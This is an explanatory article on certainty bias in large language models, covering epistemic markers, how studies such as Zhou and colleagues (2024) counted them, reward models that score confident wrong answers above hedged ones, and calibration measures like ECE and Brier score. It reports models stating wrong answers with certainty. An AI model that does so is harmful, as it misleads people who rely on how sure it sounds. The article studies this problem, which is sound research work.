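# Certainty bias in large language models and how it is measured

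## What certainty bias is

Certainty bias is the tendency of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to express more confidence than the correctness of their answers warrants, or to favour confident text more than its correctness warrants. "Bias" is used in the statistical sense of a tendency in one direction across many answers, so a single answer cannot establish it. This bias matters because people who ask questions they cannot answer themselves have little besides how the reply sounds to judge it by.

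*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studies how models express confidence and how readers respond to it. It uses the capital of Mauritania to illustrate the problem. A model might answer "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". All three answers name the correct city, but a reader would probably treat them differently. The researchers asked people which wordings they would rely on and which they would want to double-check. The reliance rate is the share of cases in which a reader accepts the model's answer instead of checking it.

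Epistemic markers are words or phrases that show how sure the speaker is, such as "I'm 100% certain" and "maybe". Markers of certainty are called strengtheners, and markers of uncertainty are called weakeners or hedges. An answer with no marker, such as "It's Nouakchott", is a plain statement.

### How a model comes to word an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The model generates the words "I'm 100% certain" in the same way as it generates the name "Nouakchott", and nothing in that process ensures that the stated certainty matches the name's probability. A model can say it is certain of a name that was only slightly more probable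 than the alternatives.

Developers shape these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model continues text in the manner of its training data. Instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) then trains it further on examples of requests and good responses, so that it answers a question instead of, for example, adding more questions.

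The next stage is training on human preferences, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a higher score if people would be likely to choose that response. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. If the people comparing responses tend to pass over hedged ones, the reward model can learn to score hedged responses lower, and training can then make the language model hedge less. Zhou and colleagues identify this stage as a key contributor to the overconfidence they observed.

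### Four places to look for confidence

Researchers who say that a model is "confident" may have any of four things in mind.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. If a model gives "Nouakchott" a probability of 0.9 as the next word, it is in one sense 90% confident. But a single answer can take many forms, and the probability is split among them. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) studied how confident and hesitant phrases in a prompt change the accuracy of a model's answers. They added up the probabilities of every accepted form of the right answer and dropped questions whose answers were longer than one word. They could not get probabilities for GPT-4, so they used its generated text instead.

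Researchers can also estimate confidence without access to token probabilities, by checking how often repeated answers agree. A researcher asks the same question ten times with the randomness switched on. Nine answers of "Nouakchott" and one of "Nouadhibou" point to higher confidence than an even split would. With longer answers, the researcher also has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Token probabilities and repeated answers both estimate intrinsic confidence, the model's own uncertainty. High confidence on either measure doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can give the same false answer all ten times. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) demonstrates that hallucinations (false or unfounded output) can come with high certainty, contrary to a common belief that they mostly signal low certainty.

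Verbalised confidence is the number a model gives when the prompt asks how confident it is, as in "Nouakchott, 95%". The model generates this number as text, token by token, like the rest of its answer, rather than measuring it. Having a stated number makes it easy to compare models with people. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that humans were about as accurate as the more advanced models and far less overconfident.

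The last of the four, wording, is where most readers encounter a model's confidence and where certainty bias, in its main sense, occurs. It is also the hardest to measure. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto divide expressions of certainty and uncertainty into several types. Strengtheners include boosters, such as "undoubtedly", which assert certainty, and factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose it. "He realizes Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong because "realizes" presupposes that the claim is true. Weakeners include approximators, such as "about" and "somewhat", which make a claim less exact, and phrases like "I think", which weaken the speaker's commitment to it. Markers that point to a source, such as "Wikipedia says" or "I heard", can strengthen or weaken a claim. Phrases like "I'm fairly certain" fall in between and have their own class, "weakened strengtheners".

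Searching for confident words is therefore not enough. "I'm not 100% sure" contains "100% sure" but is a weakener. When Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto read 100 uses of "100%" in question and answer posts from a popular pretraining dataset, 44 included a negation and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

The four measures can disagree about the same answer, so a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the others. A model might give "Nouakchott" a probability of 0.6, produce it in six attempts out of ten, state a confidence of 90% and introduce the name with "definitely". *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* uses the term "epistemic miscalibration" for cases where assertive wording fails to reflect the model's internal certainty. Zhou and colleagues saw a sign of a similar mismatch when they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens.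 Earlier work had recommended this as a remedy for poorly calibrated probabilities, but even at the maximum setting, the models still produced more strengtheners than weakeners.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, because a single answer given with 80% confidence is consistent with good calibration whether it is right or wrong.

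A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence falls below its accuracy. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added "I'm 90% sure it's..." to trivia questions and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, complete the sentence. The completion was correct 57% of the time. Because the researchers wrote the 90% themselves, the result shows how GPT-3 continues a confident sentence, not how much confidence it would express on its own. Many studies summarize such mismatches in a single number, the expected calibration error, which is the average size of the difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers.

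A text is linguistically calibrated when the certainty its words convey roughly matches its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues add that the relevant certainty is what users perceive, so the measurement depends on readers as well as the text. Faithful calibration instead compares the wording with the model's intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right. If a model gives the same false date in all ten attempts and introduces it with "certainly", the wording is faithful but misleading. The answer still counts towards certainty bias, which is defined above relative to correctness.

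Developers have adopted versions of both standards. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning. It also says Claude should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". A model could not meet these standards by hedging everything, because the document rules out conveying too little confidence and treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty.

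### Three forms of the bias

In the most visible form of certainty bias, too many of the answers that contain a marker contain a confident one, called a strengthener. The usual measure is the strengthener-weakener gap, which is the share of answers with strengtheners minus the share with weakeners. If 30 of 100 answers contain a strengthener and 12 contain a weakener, the gap is 18 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found significantly more strengtheners than weakeners in six of the nine models they tested.

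The gap does not count plain statements, which make up 58 of the 100 answers in that example, and much of the problem may lie there. A model that answers every question with "The answer is A" or "The answer is B" has a gap of zero, but if it is right half the time, its users cannot tell which answers are right. This second form, leaving uncertainty unstated, is the "reluctance" in the full title of the 2024 study, whose models rarely produced any marker unless the prompt asked for one. Whether a plain statement expresses confidence depends on how people read it, and participants in that study relied on plain statements about as often as on strengtheners.

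The third form is a preference for confident wording when the content stays the same. It shows up in judgements of text, whether those of a reward model or of a human annotator, and it is the easiest of the three to isolate because the experimenter can vary the wording and nothing else. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. They scored an answer in the form "The answer is..." and then scored the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also set out how an unbiased reward model that is capable at the task ought to rank the possibilities. Writing r for the score, C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, the ranking is

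r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

A direct correct answer should rank first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The hedged wrong answer ranks above the direct one because a mistake that carries a warning does less damage. All five reward models reversed these last two, scoring direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged ones. Their accuracy at picking out correct answers also fell by 22.6% on average when those answers contained the hedge. I think this second result is more worrying for anyone using the scores to train a model, because it means that confident wording can outweigh being right.

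A model can also make a tentative claim firmer when it rewrites someone else's text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines this kind of distortion by having another language model judge which of two texts communicates more certainty, or whether they tie. This method can handle wordings that no list of phrases would anticipate. But on pairs designed to be nearly equal in certainty, where the expected verdict was a tie, a judge could overanalyze negligible differences and give inconsistent results. This may be partly because the instructions did not set a threshold for a meaningful difference.

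The 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues generally calls the problem "overconfidence" and never uses the phrase "certainty bias". It describes models as "biased towards using strengtheners", reward modelling as "biased towards certainty" and human raters as "biased against uncertainty". "Certainty bias" is a convenient label for these findings, provided it does not hide a difference between two mechanisms. Raters may reward strengtheners, or they may only penalise weakeners and treat strengtheners and plain statements alike. Both push a model away from hedging, but only rewarding strengtheners encourages it to add "I'm certain" to a plain statement.

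### When confidence is no fault

None of these patterns is evidence of a fault unless the model's accuracy is also known. A model that is usually right can reasonably sound sure most of the time. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and uses a strengthener in 80 answers, only one of which is wrong. Its strengthener-weakener gap will be very large, but it will serve its users well. A weaker model that uses strengtheners in 30 answers and weakeners in 25 has a gap of only 5 points, but if 12 of its 30 confident answers are wrong, it is much more misleading than the first model.

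The two models differ in their confident error rate, the share of answers with a strengthener that are wrong, which is about 1% for the stronger model and 40% for the weaker one. The rate was 47% in the 2024 study, which justifies its description of the problem as overconfidence and not merely a confident style. Fein and colleagues similarly propose ranking a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, so favouring directness among correct answers is not a flaw in a reward model.

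It is harder to decide how low the confident error rate has to be. Some confident errors are unavoidable, since even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong in one of every twenty answers it gives at 95% confidence. Ordinary language also attaches no agreed number to phrases like "I'm certain" or "fairly confident". *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defines "marker confidence" as the accuracy observed when a model uses a given marker. If a model's answers containing "I'm certain" are right 53% of the time, the phrase has a marker confidence of 53% for that model. Researchers can then test whether that number holds steady from one set of questions to another. The measure is less useful to readers, who see the phrase without the 53% and will most likely take it to mean what it means when a person uses it.

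## How the 2024 study measured certainty in model answers

To find out how models word their confidence, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models the same exam questions under 49 instructions and counted the strengtheners and weakeners in the answers. Earlier researchers had mostly had models choose from fixed replies, such as percentages or a scale from low to high. Zhou and colleagues let the models use any wording and based their categories on the answers. Free wording is closer to what chatbot users see, but it makes strengtheners and weakeners much harder to count.

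### The questions and the prompts

Three of the models came from OpenAI (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) and three from Anthropic (Claude-1, Claude-2 and Claude-Instant-1, a lighter version). The other three were the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, named for how many billions of adjustable values they contain. The researchers queried all nine between June and November 2023. The percentages below describe these older models, not the systems people use today.

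The questions came from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. The researchers used five questions per subject, minus one duplicate, for a total of 284. One computer security question is how long a message digest the SHA-1 algorithm produces, with options of 160, 512, 628 and 820 bits. Because questions like this have a definite right answer, the researchers could compare how confident the wording was with whether the choice was correct. A model that guessed at random would get 25% right.

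Around each question they placed one of 49 prompts, which were of four kinds:

- One base prompt gave the subject, the question and the options, and ended with "Answer:".
- Eight prompts also asked for reasoning, for example "Explain your thought process step by step." The researchers expected that a model might reveal some doubt while reasoning, even if nobody asked for it.
- Twenty-four prompts asked for epistemic markers, for example by telling the model to give its certainty level with "a hedge or a booster".
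- Sixteen prompts asked for reasoning and markers together, for example "Using expressions of uncertainty, explain your thought process step by step."

Using many prompts makes the result less likely to depend on how one of them happens to be worded. The researchers wrote the first versions themselves and paid 29 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to paraphrase them. GPT-3.5 then produced further variations. The researchers also tried to keep the requests neutral by mentioning the hesitant option first in half of the 24 prompts that ask only for markers, and the confident option first in the other half.

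The researchers asked nine models 284 questions with each of 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries, and collected one answer to each query. They set the temperature to 0.3, which allows a little randomness, and capped each answer at 400 tokens. They gave the models no sample answers to copy, in order to imitate an ordinary user, who rarely supplies any.

### From answers to counts

There were too many answers (125,244) to read closely, so the researchers combined reading with automatic search. They read answers from each model family, noted phrases that conveyed certainty (strengtheners) or doubt (weakeners), and wrote search patterns to find those phrases in the other answers. Then they drew 100 of the labelled phrases at random and checked the labels by hand. They repeated the process six times, until more than 90% of the labels were right. The final scheme contained 76 strengtheners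 and 105 weakeners.

The most common strengtheners were "I am confident" (4,585 occurrences), "I am certain" (3,833) and "I know" (2,661). The most common weakeners were "I'm not sure" (2,338), "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (1,931) and "it is possible" (1,847).

Sixteen of the 20 most common weakeners contain a negation, usually of a word of certainty, as in "not completely certain", so the search patterns had to avoid counting such phrases as confident. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which counts hedges and boosters in models' explanations of moral judgements, ignores a marker if "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it. This keeps "not clearly" out of the confident count but does not add it to the hesitant one, whereas Zhou and colleagues list "not completely certain" as a weakener. The 2026 list has only seven boosters,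 including "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly", and none of them would match "I am confident", "I am certain" or "I know". Counts from different word lists are therefore hard to compare, even when both papers call the result "boosters" or "strengtheners".

The 90% figure also needs some care, because checking a sample of labelled phrases can expose wrong labels but not phrases that the search missed. If an answer contains a hedge that isn't on the list, the method counts it as a plain statement. The researchers built their list from the output of these models and warn that others may have to adapt it for different material. They also considered training a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, but noted that this would make the method less transparent. With a list of phrases, anyone can see why an answer was put in a given category.

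Matching phrases against a list also doesn't show what each phrase refers to. "Seems unlikely" was the fifth most common weakener, with 1,192 occurrences. In step-by-step reasoning, a model may write that option C seems unlikely while ruling it out, then give its own answer without expressing any doubt. The phrase supports the model's answer there, even though it sounds hesitant.

### How often the models used markers

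The table gives the share of answers with each type of marker. The last column is the strengthener-weakener gap in percentage points, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Any marker | Strengtheners | Weakeners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 6% | 0% | 2% | −2 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 16% | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Markers requested | 24 | 71% | 24% | 15% | +9 |
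| Markers and reasoning | 16 | 57% | 24% | 20% | +4 |
| Average without the base prompt | 48 | 57% | 20% | 14% | +6 |

When the prompt simply posed the question, only about 5% of answers contained any marker of how sure the model was (Zhou and colleagues report 5% in their text and 6% in their table). The share rose to 16% when the prompt asked for reasoning, and was 65% across the 40 prompts that explicitly requested markers.

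On average, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% had a weakener. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain this gap. Even if a tenth of the answers labelled as having a strengthener had a weakener instead, and there were no errors in the other direction, strengtheners would still be slightly more common, at 18% to 16%.

The gap depends on the type of prompt. It is 9 points where the prompts ask for markers and 4 where they also ask for reasoning, but it disappears where they ask for reasoning alone. With the base prompt, weakeners are slightly ahead, though that result rests on only about 50 answers, or 2% of the 2,556 given to that prompt. In these figures, the 2023 models leaned towards certainty when a prompt told them to express some level of confidence, and otherwise they mostly didn't say how certain they were.

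Results also varied between models. Six of the nine used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners. The GPT and LLaMA-2 models generally leaned strongly toward strengtheners, but the smallest LLaMA-2 model and Claude-Instant-1 used more weakeners. Claude-2 was closer to balanced. Two models are too few to show that smaller models hedge more because they know less, and the researchers left the effect of size to future work.

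### How often the confident answers were wrong

Answers with strengtheners, such as "I am certain", were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with weakeners, such as "I'm not sure". The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but answers with strengtheners were still wrong 47% of the time, which few readers would expect from an answer that says "I am certain".

Zhou and colleagues give the 47% in their abstract. In the body of the paper they also report that 17% of all wrong answers contained a strengthener. Both percentages count the same answers, the ones that are confident and wrong, but the first divides them by all confident answers and the second by all wrong answers. A simple identity connects them, in which the vertical bar means "given":

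p(wrong | strengthener) × p(strengthener) = p(strengthener | wrong) × p(wrong)

Each side equals the share of all answers that are both confident and wrong. The left side is 0.47 × 0.20 = 0.094, or about 9%. Dividing 0.094 by 0.17 gives the last term on the right, the overall share of wrong answers, which is roughly 55%. The same steps work for weakeners. If 14% of answers had one and 68% of those were wrong, about 9.5% of all answers were hedged and wrong.

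These figures apply the published percentages to 1,000 imaginary answers. They are approximate because the percentages are rounded averages, and they assume that no answer contained both a strengthener and a weakener.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a strengthener | 106 | 94 | 200 | 47% |
| With a weakener | 45 | 95 | 140 | 68% |
| With neither | 296 | 364 | 660 | 55% |
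| All answers | 447 | 553 | 1,000 | 55% |

Weakeners appeared in 95 of the 553 wrong answers, also about 17%, so a wrong answer was about as likely to contain a weakener as a strengthener. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained neither. The 47% alone might mislead readers into thinking that the models were usually emphatic when they were wrong.

The 94 answers out of 1,000 can correctly be reported as 47%, 17% or 9%, depending on what someone wants to know. A person looking at an answer that begins "I am certain" needs the 47%. An engineer who wants to know how many errors a filter for confident phrases could catch needs the 17%, which means the filter would miss most of them. The 9% is the share of all answers that are confident errors, but it applies only to this mixture of prompts. With the base prompt, the share of answers with strengtheners rounds to zero, so the share of confident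 errors must also be close to zero.

A definition can mix up these quantities without anyone noticing. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) describes its overconfidence rate in one sentence as a fraction of all responses, but its formula and table divide by the number of responses with strong wording. For OpenAI's GPT-4o in English, the formula gives 11%. About 42% of that model's English answers had strong wording, so the rate as a fraction of all responses would be about 5%.

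A confident error rate also needs comparing with the model's error rate overall. In the 2024 study, strengtheners lowered the chance of an error from about 55% to 47%, which is a small improvement for such emphatic language. Rathi and colleagues tested later models on 7,494 MMLU questions, and their results show why the comparison matters:

| Model, in English | Wrong overall | Wrong when strongly worded |
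|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 38% |

GPT-4o has the lowest confident error rate partly because it answers more questions correctly. The answers it words strongly are also somewhat more accurate than its average. For the two Llama models, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between strong, moderate and weak wording. Knowing that one of these models sounded sure therefore gives a reader almost no help in judging its answer, however its confident error rate compares with another model's.

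### Declining to answer

"I cannot provide a definitive answer" was the second most common weakener in the 2024 study. Sometimes a model writes this and then picks an option anyway, but sometimes it may pick none. If answers without a choice count as wrong, they lower the accuracy of the answers with weakeners, even though declining to answer is different from giving a false answer. This could explain some of the gap between 53% and 32%.

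Such a scoring decision can have a large effect. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, had two people score the answers of five newer models to factual questions, some of which lacked the information needed to answer them. The two scorers agreed closely on which answers were correct, but both had applied the same wrong rule and marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers discovered this only when they compared the labels with their own rules, and they reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

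### Answers in the middle

In the first table, 57% of answers contained some marker, but only 20% had strengtheners and 14% had weakeners. The markers in at least 23% of answers therefore belong to neither class, making this the largest of the three groups. Zhou and colleagues exclude these weakened strengtheners, such as "I'm fairly certain", when comparing strengtheners with weakeners.

This decision affects the size of the gap more than any of the labelling errors discussed above. If all the middle answers counted as confident, there would be 43% strengtheners and 14% weakeners, a gap of 29 points. If they all counted as hedges, there would be 20% strengtheners and 37% weakeners, a gap of −17 points. Neither extreme is reasonable, since "I'm fairly certain" expresses more confidence than "maybe" and less than "I'm 100% certain". But the published gap of 6 points depends on leaving these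 answers out or splitting them evenly between the two sides.

There is a good argument for leaving such phrases out, because people in the study's reader experiment disagreed about whether to rely on them, so there isn't enough evidence to put them in either category. But the gap then describes only the clear cases, and unclassified answers make up 32% of the total when models were asked for the markers without reasoning.

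Rathi and colleagues asked people to rate how certain each phrase sounded from 1 to 7, then classed ratings of 1 or 2 as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong. In English, more than half of GPT-4o's answers were moderate, 42% were strong, and only about 4% were weak. Reporting all three shares is more informative than reporting a single gap, but the lines between the classes are still hard to draw. The raters disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong, the boundary that determines how many answers count as confident. Their overall agreement in English was 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

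### What a requested marker can show

Most of the confident phrases in the 2024 study appeared because a prompt asked for a marker. This is a reasonable way to learn what a model does when it has to express confidence, and the base prompt would have produced too few markers to study, but it limits what the results can show about ordinary use. Some of the most frequent strengtheners read like entries on a form, such as "certainty level: high" and "my confidence level for this answer is high". Four phrases of this type make up about 11% of occurrences in the list of the 20 most common strengtheners. They echo the wording of prompts that asked for a "certainty level", and people would rarely see them in a normal conversation.

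The 16 prompts that combine markers with reasoning raise a more serious problem. Eight call for certainty, as in "Using expressions of certainty, explain your thought process step by step", and their eight counterparts call for uncertainty or hesitation. When a model's answer expresses certainty as instructed but is wrong, it adds to the confident error rate, even though the prompt dictated the tone. Judging from the table, these 16 prompts produced roughly two-fifths of all the answers with strengtheners. There is little reason to expect confidence expressed on instruction to go with correct answers, so the 47% is probably higher than it would be if no prompt had specified the tone.

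This objection applies less to the gap than to the confident error rate. These prompts request certainty and uncertainty equally often, so a model that followed both kinds of request equally well would have a gap of about zero. The actual gap was 4 points. The best evidence of bias comes from the 24 prompts that let the model choose between a hedge and a strengthener, where the gap was 9 points, the largest of all.

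It would help to know the confident error rate for those 24 prompts alone. The prompts that demanded certainty made little difference if that rate is close to 47%, but raised the overall figure considerably if it is much lower.

### Exam questions and ordinary questions

The multiple-choice format may partly explain the near absence of markers with the base prompt. When a prompt lists four options and ends with "Answer:", a single letter is enough, and few people would add "I think" to it. In a conversation, a question about a symptom or a legal deadline might get several paragraphs in reply, with some claims hedged and others not, and a single label for the whole answer would be much harder to justify. All 125,244 answers also respond to the same 284 questions, which limits how far the results generalise, however many prompts and models the study used.

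Sadi and colleagues tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use, because they never asked them to express confidence. In May 2026 they asked five open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, once in full and once without the detail that identified the subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The only general instruction was to answer accurately and concisely.

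The researchers sorted the wording of the answers into three levels by hand. "Assertive" covered words such as "definitely", "hedged" covered phrases such as "I think", and a middle level covered plain statements and mild qualifications such as "likely". Of the wrong answers, 2.1% were assertive, 24.7% were hedged, and 73.2% were in the middle. These results match those from the 2024 study's base prompt in one respect. Models rarely use strengtheners when not asked for markers, even when they are wrong.

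The newer models hedged more than the 2023 models. Even on the complete questions, they hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their correct ones, or about 14% overall. In 2023, 2% of answers to the base prompt contained weakeners. This comparison doesn't measure progress, because the models, questions and coding all differ, and many of the newer questions called for a written answer instead of a letter.

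Hedging by the newer models also gave only limited warning of errors. Across both versions of the questions, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Sadi and colleagues measured how well the three levels separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded less confidently than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The wording scored 0.56, mainly because most answers, right or wrong, fell into the same middle level.

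Hand coding also left some doubt about the labels. When both scorers first rated the same answers for uncertainty, their agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale like the one above. They reread the definitions, rated the answers again and agreed on every one. This suggests that the definitions were usable once both scorers read them the same way, but not that a new scorer would read them that way from the start.

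The 2024 figures are also limited because they come entirely from English. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same questions in five languages, with sample answers that contained both confident and hesitant phrases. It used strong wording in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its answers had weak wording. These differences broadly follow the habits of human speakers, so a large strengthener-weakener gap in one language may partly reflect how people normally talk in it. The confident error rate was lowest in English and reached 18% in Mandarin.

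## How certainty bias differs from calibration error

A measure of certainty bias has to account for both the direction of a model's bias and the correctness of its answers. The strengthener-weakener gap shows whether a model's wording leans toward certainty or doubt, but not whether its answers are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy but doesn't show the direction of the mismatch, so an overconfident model can get the same score as an underconfident one.

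### The formulas

To calculate ECE, researchers need a confidence between 0 and 1 for every answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right. They sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If there are N answers in all, and bin k contains nₖ of them with mean confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

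The vertical bars make every difference positive, so being 10 points too confident adds as much as being 10 points too hesitant. Without the bars, and with accuracy subtracted from confidence, the same sum gives the signed confidence gap:

signed gap = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (cₖ − aₖ) = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive signed gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "confidence exceeds accuracy, on average", which is a positive gap.

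The Brier score works on single answers instead of bins. With zᵢ equal to 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model's stated confidence is c. The expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence can't improve the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

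None of these numbers measures discrimination separately, which is whether a model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which the previous section applied to wording. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Four models with 100 answers each

The table compares four imaginary models. It treats a strengthener as a confidence of 0.9 and a weakener as 0.1, so each model's answers fall into two bins. These values are close to the rates at which people relied on such phrases in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The numbers in brackets show how many answers were right, and the strengthener-weakener gap is in percentage points.

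| Model | Strengtheners (right) | Weakeners (right) | Strengthener-weakener gap | ECE | Signed gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 (81) | 10 (1) | +80 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 50 (25) | 50 (25) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90 (45) | 10 (1) | +80 | 0.36 | +0.36 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 10 (9) | 90 (45) | −80 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Model 3's answers with strengtheners express a confidence of 0.9 but are right half the time. This difference of 0.4, on 90% of its answers, adds 0.36 to its calibration error. Its answers with weakeners express a confidence of 0.1 and are right a tenth of the time, so they add nothing.

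Models 1 and 2 show that neither the strengthener-weakener gap nor ECE can substitute for the other. Model 1 uses strengtheners far more often than weakeners but has no calibration error, because 90% of its confident answers are right. Model 2 uses both equally often but has the worst ECE of the four models, because its answers are right 50% of the time whether it says "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure".

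Models 1 and 3 have the same strengthener-weakener gap, but only Model 3 has certainty bias. Half of its confident answers are wrong, compared with 10% of Model 1's.

Models 3 and 4 have the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC, but they fail in opposite ways. A trusting reader would accept 45 false answers from Model 3 and only one from Model 4, but would needlessly look up 45 of Model 4's correct answers. Someone who saw only the ECE could recommend more hedging for both models, which would make Model 4 worse.

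The signed gap separates those two, but opposite errors can cancel in it. Model 2 is 40 points too confident on its strengtheners and 40 points too hesitant on its weakeners, so its signed gap is zero. A signed gap of zero therefore shows good calibration only if the ECE is also low.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, asked models from 2023 to state their confidence and found real examples of these patterns. When judging whether sentences were positive or negative, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time with a mean confidence of 78.5%. When picking out names in text, GPT-3.5 was right 82.7% of the time with a mean confidence of 95.5%. Their ECEs were almost the same, at 13.5 and 12.7 points, although GPT-4 was underconfident and GPT-3.5 overconfident.

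Groot and Valdenegro-Toro therefore report a signed measure, the net calibration error, alongside ECE. It subtracts confidence from accuracy, so negative values mean overconfidence, the reverse of the convention used here. The sign is easy to misread. At one point their paper describes GPT-3.5's score of −74.8 on maths problems as underconfidence, although the model's mean confidence was 99.8% and it was right 25% of the time.

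Reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately keeps them from cancelling out. If O is the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins and U the part from underconfident ones, then ECE is O + U and the signed gap is O − U. LLaMA-2 70B had an ECE of 13.4 points and a net underconfidence of 10.4 on the positive-or-negative task, so U was 11.9 and O was 1.5. *V-ECE* (2026) makes a similar split, but measures confidence in whichever of two outcomes the model rates as more likely. If the two outcomes are "right" and "wrong", a confidence of 0.1 in an answer becomes a confidence of 0.9 that the answer is wrong. Model 4 is overconfident on that definition, because its confidence that its answers are wrong is higher than the share that are wrong. Papers that report "overconfidence" may therefore disagree because they define it differently.

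### A calibrated model that always sounds sure

In all four examples the confidence came from the wording, but many studies calculate ECE from token probabilities. Suppose a fifth model answers 100 questions. It gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 on 50 of them and gets 45 right, and a probability of 0.5 on the other 50 and gets 25 right. The ECE of its token probabilities is 0, and their AUROC is 0.74, the same as Model 1's. But it writes every answer as a plain statement, such as "The answer is A", even when the probability is 0.5.

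Its readers can't see any of this information. Since people rely on plain statements almost as often as on strengtheners, a plain statement can count as 0.9 too. The text then conveys 0.9 confidence in every answer, while 70 of the 100 answers are right. The text's ECE and signed gap are both 0.20, and its AUROC is 0.5. The strengthener-weakener gap is 0 because there are no markers to count.

A low ECE for this model shows that its token probabilities are well calibrated, but it doesn't measure how certain the model's prose sounds. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measure this kind of mismatch directly in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*

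The chatbots in the 2024 study resemble the fifth model in their wording, since they rarely used markers unless asked. Their token probabilities may be less well calibrated than the fifth model's. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that RLHF may harm the calibration of output probabilities. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found such a decline relative to the base model. But if a developer restored the calibration and changed nothing else, the model would still write "The answer is A" every time.

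### The temperature test

The temperature test by Zhou and colleagues used a known remedy for poorly calibrated probabilities. The software divides a model's raw token scores by the temperature, T, before converting them into probabilities. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, so two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1 have 75% and 25% at T = 2. RLHF may concentrate a model's probability on text that the reward model would score highly, and a higher temperature spreads it out again.

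The lean towards strengtheners persisted at the maximum temperature, so the researchers concluded that a model's calibration is separate from its linguistic calibration.

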